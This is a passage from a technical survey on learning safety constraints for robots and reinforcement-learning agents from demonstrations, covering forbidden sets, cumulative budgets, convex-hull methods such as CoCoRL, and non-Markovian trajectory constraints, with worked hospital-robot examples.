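Chou and colleagues first generate such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling, which treats an entire trajectory as a single point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstration, the sampler picks a random direction, moves a random distance along it within the set of valid, lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly. If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the limits on the controls are ignored, the set is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the two points where each line leaves it. In other cases, the sampler tries a step and shortens the range of possible steps if the resulting trajectory is invalid or its cost is too high.

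The second step divides the feature space into cells $z_1, \ldots, z_G$ and looks for a label $O(z)$ for each, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, such that

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every sampled trajectory. This is an integer program, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist.

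When the constraint was a list of squares, the robot's demonstrations could not show whether the passage or the mud square was forbidden. A constraint on features can resolve this. Suppose the feature is the type of ground and the passage is paved. The demonstrations give $O(\text{paved}) = 0$, and the muddy route gives $O(\text{paved}) + O(\text{mud}) \ge 1$, so mud must be unsafe.

Most trajectories that have a lower cost than a demonstration reveal little about which cells are unsafe. If such a trajectory passes through ten cells that no demonstration visited, at least one of them is unsafe, but that excludes only one of the 1,024 ways to label them safe or unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short segments of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If moving a single point into an unvisited cell lowers the cost, that cell must be unsafe. This method requires a cost function for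 which a lower-cost segment always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, as when costs add up over the steps.

Many labellings may still fit the data. To find which cells are certainly unsafe, the method sets one cell at a time to safe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, the cell is unsafe in every labelling that fits.

Chou and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region to test how much the lower-cost trajectories contribute. The feature is position, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets.

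| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also fit the cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. No task on this grid has a shorter path that passes through just one of the two, so further shortest-path demonstrations could not show which of the three sets is correct.

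Another experiment used a real feature, the steepness of the ground. A simulated robot that steered like a car had to cross hilly terrain as quickly as possible without entering any slope of 0.05 or more, where it would slip. Chou and colleagues divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into cells 0.005 wide. From a single demonstration and 10,000 sampled trajectories, the method recovered the limit of 0.05 exactly. One demonstration was enough because it crossed many places with different slopes, and each gave information about every other place with the same slope. However, the test was favourable because the researchers supplied the one feature that mattered and the true limit fell on a boundary between cells. If the limit had been 0.052 and the demonstration had touched a slope of 0.051, the method would have marked the whole cell up to 0.055 as safe.

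### How far the guarantees reach

For systems that move in discrete steps, Chou and colleagues prove that every cell their method marks as certainly unsafe is unsafe, if no cell contains both safe and unsafe values. If some cells contain both, the marked cells may extend beyond the true unsafe region by up to $R$, the radius of the smallest ball containing the largest cell.

Continuous motion is harder because the method records it only at intervals. A path may enter the unsafe region between two recorded points, and the method may then mark the wrong cell. The margin therefore grows to $R + D$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two points on any sampled segment. For a constraint on features, the margin becomes $L(R + D)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the features change with position.

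These margins can be too wide to be useful. In an experiment with a simulated car, the margin was 8.2 units on a map plotted 8 units wide, so the guarantee ruled out almost nothing. The actual errors were much smaller, a few cells outside the unsafe region. According to the 2018 paper, the bound is quite conservative in practice and further demonstrations remove such errors.

The guarantee also covers only the marked cells. Unmarked cells may be unsafe, and in the grid experiments the marked region was usually much smaller than the true unsafe region. For example, if the demonstrator minimizes path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration reveals no unsafe cells because no shorter path exists. The method can label the remaining cells by favouring an expected property, such as smooth boundaries, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Scobee and Sastry object that Chou and colleagues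 give no principle for choosing this property. Scobee and Sastry's own likelihood ranks the candidate constraints, but it cannot guarantee that any of them is correct.

Everything above assumes that the demonstrator is optimal or that there is a known bound on how suboptimal they are. For people steering a car in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero as the cost rose. This experiment had the largest errors of all their grid experiments.

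### Learning the boundaries of a box

A grid becomes impractical when the constraint involves several features. With 30 cells per feature, six features need 729 million cells. Chou and colleagues therefore offer a second version in which the designer specifies a shape, such as a box, and the method finds its parameters. A box over six features has only twelve unknowns, an upper and a lower limit for each feature.

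Knowing the shape of the unsafe region also allows conclusions about values that no trajectory visited. On a grid of positions, the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within one step of the region's edge, because a path that goes deeper crosses several unsafe states. If the region is known to be a box, everything between two unsafe corners must also be unsafe. If the unsafe values of a feature form one interval and the demonstrations visited values on both sides of it, all values further out than those visited must be safe. On a larger U-shaped region, the grid version used eleven demonstrations, while a version that assumed three boxes recovered the region exactly from six of them.

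In the largest of these tests, a simulated arm with seven joints had to carry a cup without spilling it. The state was the seven joint angles, but the constraint applied to two features calculated from them, the hand's position and its orientation. The hand had to stay inside a box-shaped region and within 3 degrees of level in two directions. The method recovered these limits almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations. Sampling took 12.5 minutes and solving the program took 1.2 seconds.

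Chou and colleagues then had a person demonstrate the task five times in virtual reality. They did not know exactly how suboptimal these demonstrations were, so the method treated some safe trajectories as unsafe and forbade hand rotations that were allowed. The fifth demonstration included such rotations and largely corrected the error. Inferring constraints from suboptimal behaviour has this weakness in general, because a person may avoid something that is merely inconvenient.

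The guarantees for this version depend on the assumed shape being correct. If a robot must avoid two separate ranges of speed and the designer allows for only one, the method may find no solution, or may find a single range that fits the data but is wrong. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that real constraints generally do not have a simple known shape, and suggest approximating them with several simple pieces.

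### Constraints from optimality conditions

Sampling can be slow when the dynamics allow few alternative trajectories. Another approach is to calculate what constraint would make the demonstration optimal, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that constrained optima satisfy under mild assumptions.

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is $(v-5)^2$, so its preferred speed is 5 km/h, but in the demonstration it drives at 3. The slope of the cost at that speed is $2(3-5) = -4$, so driving faster would have been cheaper. For a constraint of the form $cv \le d$, the KKT conditions are

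$$-4 + \lambda c = 0, \qquad \lambda(3c - d) = 0, \qquad 3c \le d, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint limits the robot. The first condition requires $\lambda$ and $c$ to be positive, and the second then gives $d = 3c$, which is a speed limit of 3 km/h. The method can only learn about a constraint that affected the demonstration. If the robot had driven at 5 km/h, the slope would have been zero, so $\lambda = 0$ would have satisfied the conditions and any limit of 5 km/h or more would have fitted.

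Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, apply this idea to systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. They look for affine constraints of the form $c_i^\top x_t \le d_i$, where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$. Each constraint bounds a weighted sum of the state's components. This sum acts as a feature, and the method learns both its weights and the bound.

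Papadimitriou and Li show that a constraint on an $n$-dimensional state can be recovered exactly, up to scale, by solving linear equations, given $n$ linearly independent states on its boundary. If a robot runs along a straight fence and passes through the points (1, 3) and (2, 2), the fence must lie on the line $x + y = 4$, and any point on the robot's path away from the fence shows which side is permitted. This method requires knowing how many constraints there are and when the robot was touching each one, which Papadimitriou and Li call strong assumptions.

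Without that knowledge, they look for constraints that come as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions. With $U$ for the sequence of controls, $L$ for the cost plus the constraint values weighted by $\lambda$, and $g$ for the list of constraint values $c_i^\top x_t - d_i$, they minimise

$$\|\nabla_U L\|^2 + (\lambda^\top g)^2 + \rho_1 \sum_i \|c_i\|^2 + \rho_2 \|\lambda\|^2$$

while requiring that the demonstration obeys the constraints and that no multiplier is negative. The first two terms measure how far the conditions are from holding, and the last two keep the solution unique at each step. (In the last two terms, $c_i$ includes the bound $d_i$ as an extra component.) The algorithm fixes the constraint and solves for the multipliers, then fixes the multipliers and solves for the constraint, and repeats. Each half is a least-squares problem with a single solution. The alternation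 converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best solution overall.

If the number of constraints is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time as long as each improves the fit by more than a chosen threshold, much like Scobee and Sastry's greedy procedure. Papadimitriou and Li report that in simulations their method inferred less conservative constraints than a recent baseline, with comparable safety, and worked with noisy and suboptimal demonstrations.

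Affine constraints that must all hold at once can only permit a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If some demonstrations pass to the left of a flower bed and others to the right, any set of these constraints that permits both routes also permits driving through the flowers. A box-shaped unsafe region can cover the flower bed and leave both routes permitted, since the permitted area is everything outside the box.

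### Where the features come from

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the features or state variables by hand and knew the true constraint. A designer who doesn't know the constraint can't use it to guide that choice. Leaving out a relevant feature makes different situations look identical, but including every available measurement increases the computation needed for the search and the chance of finding a constraint that fits the demonstrations by accident.

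Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, proposes starting with many features and selecting the few on which the constraint depends. The thesis uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For a feature with cumulative distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$ in the two samples, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

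$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

For the delivery robot, one could compare the demonstrations with runs generated by the nominal model. The number of unpaved squares crossed is always zero in the demonstrations but above zero in 96.5% of nominal runs, so $D = 0.965$. The battery's charge at departure has the same distribution in both, so $D$ is close to zero and the learner can drop this feature. However, the distance driven also gives $D = 0.965$, because 96.5% of nominal runs are shorter than the paved route. The test cannot show that the longer distance is only a side effect of avoiding soft ground.

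Gaurav's procedure includes a step for features that carry overlapping information. The thesis compares the procedure with four baseline selection methods based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The test environments vary in the number of states and actions, and include simulated robots and a driving task built from recordings of highway traffic.

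Selection can also discard a feature that matters. If neither the demonstrations nor the nominal runs contain an emergency, the emergency feature is constant, so $D$ is zero and the learner drops the feature. The learned constraint then cannot make an exception for emergencies, even if later demonstrations contain some, unless the learner repeats the selection.

Decision trees can find combinations of features that the designer did not supply. A tree splits the data with simple questions, such as whether the ground is paved or whether the speed is above 5 km/h. A one-class tree needs only examples of acceptable behaviour, and its splits enclose those examples in boxes in feature space. The conditions that define each box are joined by "and", and the boxes are joined by "or". If the demonstrations include emergency runs and a feature records them, such a tree could produce the rule "paved,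 or mud and emergency", which no combination of single-feature bans could express.

A hospital manager could read this rule and correct it. The manager might need to, because a one-class tree forbids everything outside its boxes, including gravel paths that the robot has never had a reason to use. Larger boxes would permit more unfamiliar behaviour, but the demonstrations alone do not show how large they can safely be.

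## Budgets on accumulated cost

A ban on mud treats one muddy square and fifty muddy squares alike. The hospital may not mind a little mud on the wheels, so long as the robot does not bring too much dirt into the wards overall. A cumulative constraint, with a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a budget $\xi$, can express this:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi.$$

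A Markov decision process with one or more such costs and budgets is called a constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $G(\pi)$ among those that meet every budget.

Suppose the muddy route leaves 10 units of dirt on the delivery robot's wheels, the grass route 4 and the paved route none, and the budget is 2 units per run (with $\gamma = 1$, as before). The robot can take the grass route on half its runs and the paved route on the rest. It then picks up 2 units on average, and its average route length falls from 6 to 5. No other policy within the budget has a shorter average. If the robot mixed the muddy and paved routes instead, it could take the muddy route on only one run in five, for an average length of 5.4.

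An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in a given state. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* points out that a constrained one may have only random optimal policies.

### Counting visits

The constraint is easier to handle if we describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

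$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_t = s, a_t = a]\right].$$

The expected total cost is the number of visits to each pair times the cost of that pair, added up over all pairs:

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Since the costs are fixed numbers, this is linear in $\mu_\pi$. The expected reward has the same form, with $r$ in place of $c$.

Liu and colleagues stress that the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. Suppose the robot reaches a patch of mud only if it turns off the path at two junctions in a row. A robot that never turns off never crosses the mud, and one that always turns off crosses it in every run. A robot that turns off with probability 1/2 at each junction has a policy exactly halfway between the two, but it crosses the mud in only a quarter of its runs. The occupancy measure halfway between the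 two corresponds to crossing the mud in half the runs. The robot can achieve this by tossing a coin at the start to decide which of the two policies to follow for the whole run.

With a finite table of states and actions, finding the best policy is now a linear program, a standard problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le \xi,$$

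$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \mu(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The last condition keeps the visits consistent, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The solution gives the policy directly, as $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')$. In the example with two junctions, this formula gives a robot that turns off with probability 1/2 at the first junction and always at the second.

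### The price of a constraint

When the table is too large for a linear program, many algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the same device as in the KKT conditions. They look for

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; G(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - \xi\bigr).$$

The multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises it when the policy is over budget and lowers it when under budget. According to Liu and colleagues, this problem has the same optimal value as the original, even though the original is not convex in the policy.

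One more unit of dirt in the budget would let the robot take the grass route on another quarter of its runs, which would shorten the average route by 0.5. The matching penalty is therefore 0.5 per unit of dirt. With this penalty, the grass route totals 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6, the same as the paved route, and the muddy route totals 8. If the budget were 10 or more, the robot could take the muddy route every time, and the penalty would be zero. With the penalty at 0.5, the robot avoids mud but is indifferent between grass and pavement, so a fixed penalty cannot fully replace the budget here.

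### Hard and soft limits

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) considers the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A policy that uses 0 units in nine runs out of ten and 30 in the tenth averages 3 units, so it meets the rule as a soft constraint. It does not meet the rule as a hard constraint, because one run uses ten times the limit. This may be fine if the limit comes from the electricity bill, but not if it comes from the heat a motor can withstand.

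A budget on average energy use limits how often a run can far exceed it. Energy use is never negative, so with an average of 3 units, at most one run in ten can use 30 units or more, and at most one in a hundred can use 300 or more.

Gaurav's thesis also extends the learning method to probabilistic constraints, which limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. If at most 5% of runs may use more than 3 units, the policy above is no longer acceptable. A policy that uses 30 units in 5% of runs and at most 3 in the rest is still acceptable, because the constraint limits only how often runs exceed the threshold, not by how much.

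Liu and colleagues distinguish hard from soft constraints by the size of the budget. If the budget equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, the constraint is hard. When no run can cost less than zero, the average can be zero only if practically every run costs zero. A forbidden set is therefore a cumulative constraint with a cost of 1 for each forbidden pair and a budget of zero. The hard version of the energy rule is harder to express this way because it needs a cost of 1 for any run that uses more than 3 units, and that cost is not a sum of costs for individual steps.

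Gaurav and colleagues argue for soft constraints because an agent in a random environment can rarely rule out a violation. Soft constraints also tolerate noisy sensors and occasional violations by the expert. One muddy run in a thousand would prevent Scobee and Sastry's method from inferring a ban on mud, but it would add only 0.01 to the average amount of dirt.

### Learning the cost from an expert

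Gaurav and colleagues assume that the reward is known and infer a single cost function. They fix the budget in advance, because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. In its theoretical form, their method keeps a list $\Pi$ of policies and alternates between two steps. The first finds the best policy under the current cost and adds it to the list. The second chooses a new cost that solves

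$$\max_c\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_E) \le \xi,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This makes the cheapest policy on the list as expensive as possible while keeping the expert within the budget.

Suppose the expert takes the grass route on half its runs and the paved route on the others, the budget is 2, and the cost of a route can be anything from 0 to 10. At first all costs are 0, so the learner takes the muddy route. The expert never takes that route, so the second step can raise its cost to 10. The best policy is now to take the muddy route on 20% of runs and the grass route on the rest. To make this policy's average cost as high as possible, the second step raises the cost of grass, but only to 4, because the expert's average cost then reaches the budget. The learner now splits its runs evenly between the grass and paved routes, as the expert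 does.

The method finds the true costs here, but its estimate of 10 for mud comes from the upper limit. The expert would behave the same way if mud had any cost above 6, because mud would still be a worse use of the budget than grass.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the loop ends at the expert's policy if there are finitely many policies, rewards are never negative, and no other policy earns the same expected reward as the expert. The expert is always within the budget, so any other policy that the first step finds must earn more than the expert. Now consider a cost proportional to the reward,

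$$\hat c(s,a) = \frac{\xi\, r(s,a)}{G(\pi_E)}.$$

Under this cost function, the expert's accumulated cost is exactly $\xi$, and every policy with a higher reward than the expert's has an accumulated cost above $\xi$. The second step can therefore always exclude every policy on the list until the loop reaches the expert.

The proof is about the expert's behaviour and does not guarantee that the inferred constraint is correct. A cost proportional to the reward amounts to the rule "earn no more than the expert did", which has nothing to do with dirt and would be useless on another task. If we add 6 to each route's reward to avoid negative numbers, this cost for the robot is 6 on the muddy route, 4 on the grass route and 0 on the paved one. The budget of 2 would then also allow the muddy route on a third of runs, with the same average length as the expert's runs. The assumption that no other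 policy earns the expert's reward rules out such ties.

The practical version uses neural networks for the policy and the cost, and estimates averages from recorded runs. Instead of the cheapest policy on the list, it considers a weighted mixture $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ of all of them. This is easier to optimise, but the guarantee no longer holds. The cost network minimises

$$-J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) + \kappa \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_E) - \xi\bigr),$$

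where $\kappa$ is a fixed weight. The first term raises the cost of earlier policies, and the second lowers the expert's cost when it exceeds the budget. Gaurav and colleagues also tried a Lagrange multiplier in place of the fixed weight. On the grid where they tested it, the multiplier oscillated, and the share of expert runs that satisfied the inferred constraint fell during training.

If the learner's runs resemble the expert's, the two terms push the cost of the same states in opposite directions. The method therefore gives these runs less weight, although this improved the results only slightly.

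### Results on grids, robots and highways

Gaurav and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with known constraints: two 7-by-7 grids, two versions of a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and two walking robots that had to stay on one side of a line. They compared it with two baselines. One was the method of Anwar and colleagues, which infers bans. The other adapted generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner when the network misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and inferred costs.

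| Environment | Imitation baseline | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart, stay to the right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart, stay near the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If the true cost is always 0 or 1, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25, so several of the baseline results are no better than that constant guess. Gaurav and colleagues add that the method of Anwar and colleagues may need more careful tuning for each environment.

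The methods differed less in their policies than in their inferred costs. The new method came closest to the expert's pattern of visits in five of the six environments, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only on Grid A. On HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's visits better, even though its inferred constraint was much less accurate.

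These experiments are a limited test of soft constraints, because the underlying rules forbade certain states or moves. On the grids, the researchers set the budget to 0.99 so that a single visit to a forbidden cell, at a cost of 1, would exceed it. That works for a policy that always takes the same path. But if the budget limits the average cost over many runs, 0.99 allows one visit to a forbidden cell in 99 runs out of 100.

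The choice of budget also matters more than the rescaling argument implies, because that argument requires a cost that can take any value, and the network's output always lies between 0 and 1. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget on the grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the network assigned high costs to more cells and its error grew. For the carts and walking robots, they chose the budget by trying two values, which is harder when the true constraint is unknown.

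A little randomness in the environment helped. On Grid A, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when 10% of moves went in a random direction, because the runs covered more states. With 50% random moves, the error was back at 0.08.

They also applied the method to recordings of traffic on German highways. It learned from about 100 trajectories how the gap to the car in front should depend on speed. The inferred minimum gap, measured between the centres of the cars, was about 60 to 80 metres at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres at 144 km/h, or roughly three to four seconds of driving at either speed. The baselines gave similar gaps at the lower speed and 160 to 180 metres at the higher one. These distances are plausible, but nobody knows the true constraint, so the experiment cannot show which method is more accurate.

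The method can learn only one constraint. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the expert is suboptimal, the method will infer a different constraint under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal.

### Safe mixtures of demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by not using the reward. Their method, CoCoRL, learns from several demonstrators that pursue different, unknown goals under the same constraints. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, but the weights, the budgets and the number of constraints can be unknown. When there are finitely many states and actions, this assumption doesn't rule out any cost function, because each state-action pair can have its own feature.

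The method accepts a policy if its feature expectations $\bar\phi(\pi)$ lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators', the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\bar\phi(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \bar\phi(\pi_i), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Suppose three robots demonstrate deliveries in the hospital, and the two features are units of dirt and minutes spent in a busy corridor. Robot A averages 1 unit and 5 minutes, robot B 5 units and 1 minute, and robot C 1 unit and 1 minute. The hull is the triangle with corners (1, 5), (5, 1) and (1, 1). A new policy that averages 3 units and 3 minutes lies halfway between A and B, so the method accepts it.

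To see why this is safe, suppose the hospital's actual rule is that twice the dirt plus the minutes must not exceed 11 on average. Robot A scores 7 and robot B scores 11, so the new policy scores 9, halfway between them. An average of numbers that are all at most 11 cannot exceed 11. The same holds for any weights $w$ and any budget $\xi$ that the demonstrators met:

$$J_c(\pi) = w \cdot \bar\phi(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, J_c(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \alpha_i\, \xi = \xi.$$

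The demonstrators must be safe for this, but they need not be optimal. To find the best policy for a new task, the method turns each side of the hull into a cumulative constraint. The triangle gives three: at least 1 unit of dirt, at least 1 minute in the corridor, and a sum of at most 6. Any algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then optimise the new reward.

The guarantee concerns averages, so individual runs can be much worse. It also requires the demonstrators' true feature expectations, which in practice are estimated from recorded runs. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs. If each demonstrator supplies only one run, as human drivers often do, a lucky run can make an unsafe policy look safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest shrinking the hull to allow for this uncertainty, but if the uncertainty is large, there may be no hull left. The alternative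 is to assume more, for example that every recorded run is itself safe.

### Tests on new tasks and in new environments

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three methods that turn the shared constraints into a penalty. The first infers a reward for each demonstrator and averages them, the second infers individual rewards and a common penalty, and the third receives the true rewards and infers only the penalty. A fourth baseline copies the demonstrators perfectly and chooses whichever copied policy scores best on the new task.

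On 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations it approached the highest reward possible for a safe policy. None of the penalty methods learned safe policies, including the one given the true rewards. Copying the demonstrations worked as well as CoCoRL until the environment changed. The demonstrations came from a grid where 20% of actions were random, and on a grid without randomness, the copied policies exceeded the limits because the same actions led to different numbers of visits. CoCoRL transferred the limits and computed a new policy that stayed within them.

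The second experiment simulated a car at a four-way intersection. The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was to go straight. CoCoRL learned to do this safely, whereas the copying baseline had no suitable policy to copy. CoCoRL also remained safe when the other drivers were defensive in the demonstrations but aggressive in the test. Crashes also lowered the reward, and the penalty method usually avoided them, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward.

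"Safe" here means within the budgets, which allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps, leaving the road in up to 10%, and speeding or driving too close in up to 20% each. By this standard, a robot that collides with something in 4% of its steps would be safe, though no hospital would accept it. The researchers also gave CoCoRL only the four features that the true constraints depended on. They expect it to work with all nine of the simulation's features, but only with more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

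### What lies outside the hull

To guarantee safety, CoCoRL rejects every policy outside the hull, even if it is safe. In the hospital, it rejects a policy that averages 4 units of dirt and 4 minutes in the corridor. This policy is safe if the true rule limits each feature to 5, but unsafe if the rule limits their sum to 6. All three demonstrators obey both rules, so the learner cannot tell from their runs which rule is true. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set that a learner can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions.

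It also rejects a policy with 2 units of dirt and half a minute in the corridor, although it accepts one with 2 units and a full minute. The method does not assume that time in the corridor is undesirable, so it allows for the possibility that the robot has to spend at least a minute there, perhaps to check on patients. A designer who knows that more dirt and more time in the corridor never make a delivery safer could also accept every policy with no more of either than some policy in the hull, without losing the guarantee.

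If the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards are also weighted sums of the features, some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe. One example is a policy that averages half a unit of dirt and 7 minutes in the corridor. Any such reward that makes robot A's policy at least as good as those of B and C, without making all three equally good, makes this policy better than A's, so robot A would have chosen it if it had been allowed. Even under these assumptions, the policy with 4 units and 4 minutes remains uncertain, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a learner should ask for more information about such policies.

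More varied demonstrations enlarge the hull. If the demonstrators are optimal for sufficiently varied rewards of this form, the hull eventually contains an optimal policy for practically every new task of the same kind. This can take many demonstrations, because the learner may need one at nearly every corner of the true safe region, and with $n$ constraints and $d$ features the number of corners can grow in proportion to $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$. At the simulated intersection, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations before it earned high rewards. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car used a default supplied by the researchers, standing still before the intersection.

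## Constraints on whole trajectories

A cumulative constraint adds up the costs of individual steps. A trajectory constraint assigns a cost $c(\tau)$ to the complete run and limits its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[c(\tau)\right] \le \xi.$$

Liu and colleagues give this definition alongside the cumulative one. Here $c$ can be any function of the sequence of states and actions, and if it is a sum of step costs, the constraint is cumulative. If $c$ is 1 for each run that uses more than 3 units of energy and 0 for every other run, a budget of zero gives the hard energy rule and a budget of 0.05 gives the probabilistic one. The form suits tasks with a limited number of steps, since a run that never ends has no complete trajectory to evaluate.

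### Trajectories in the method and in the constraint

Many methods work with whole trajectories but infer constraints on single steps. Scobee and Sastry calculate the probability of each trajectory, and Chou and colleagues sample trajectories that achieve a better objective value than a demonstration, but both return a forbidden set. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fits a dynamics model to the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would earn more reward, which it treats as evidence of what the constraint forbids. The learned constraint is a neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ whose output must not exceed zero at any step, so it also defines a forbidden set.

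Other methods give the whole trajectory a score but calculate it from the steps. The product of step scores that Anwar and colleagues use is an example, because taking its logarithm turns it into a sum:

$$-\log \zeta_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t -\log \zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

This is an ordinary cumulative cost, to which a step with a score of 0.99 adds 0.01 and a step with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. Anwar and colleagues therefore say that their method learns "arbitrary Markovian constraints", meaning constraints that depend only on the current state and action.

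A trajectory constraint can express more than the earlier forms only if its cost cannot be broken down into separate scores for each step. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) describes constraints as often non-Markovian, meaning that whether a step is acceptable can depend on what happened before it. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle's average speed over a period of time. Suppose the hospital limits the delivery robot to an average of 5 km/h over any two consecutive minutes. If the robot drives at 6, 2, 6 and 2 km/h in successive minutes, it complies, because every two-minute average is 4 km/h. If it drives at 6, 6, 2 and 2 km/h, it breaks the rule in the first two minutes, even though it spends as long at each speed as before.

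### The wash-mat rule

Suppose a corridor in the hospital leads to a muddy yard, a wash mat and the ward. The robot can visit the yard or the mat and then return to the corridor. The hospital's rule is that a robot that has crossed mud must pass over the mat before it enters the ward. The rule allows the first of these runs and forbids the second:

1. corridor, mud, corridor, mat, corridor, ward
2. corridor, mat, corridor, mud, corridor, ward

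Both runs contain the same six state-action pairs, once each: going from the corridor to the mud, coming back, going from the corridor to the mat, coming back, entering the ward, and stopping there. A forbidden set therefore rules out both runs if it contains any of these pairs and permits both otherwise. Feature constraints are forbidden sets, so the same applies to them. Without discounting, a cumulative constraint gives both runs the same total, since it adds the same six costs in a different order, so no budget can permit one run and rule out the other.

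Discounting does not help, even though it makes later costs count for less and so makes the total depend on the order. Let $M$ be the discounted cost of a trip to the mud and back at the start of a run, $K$ the cost of a trip to the mat and back, and $W$ the cost of entering the ward and stopping. Each trip takes two steps, so it multiplies the cost of everything after it by $\gamma^2$.

| Places visited from the corridor | Allowed? | Discounted cost |
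|---|---|---|
| Ward | Yes | $W$ |
| Mud, ward | No | $M + \gamma^2 W$ |
| Mud, mat, ward | Yes | $M + \gamma^2 K + \gamma^4 W$ |
| Mat, mud, ward | No | $K + \gamma^2 M + \gamma^4 W$ |

The allowed runs must cost at most $\xi$ and the others must cost more. Comparing the first two rows gives $M > (1-\gamma^2)W$. Comparing the second and third gives $K < (1-\gamma^2)W$, and comparing the last two gives $K > M$. Together these require

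$$M > (1-\gamma^2)W > K > M,$$

which is impossible. No choice of step costs, discount factor and budget can reproduce the rule, even if some costs are negative.

More demonstrations would not help a learner that infers a forbidden set. If every demonstration follows the first run, the learner permits all six pairs and therefore the second run too. Scobee and Sastry point out that methods that infer only a reward are poorly suited to non-Markovian objectives, but their own constraint sets have the same limitation.

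The difficulty depends on what the state includes. If the state included whether the wheels were muddy, entering the ward with muddy wheels would be an ordinary forbidden state-action pair. But a designer would have to suspect that the wheels matter before adding this to the state.

### Learning from runs labelled safe or unsafe

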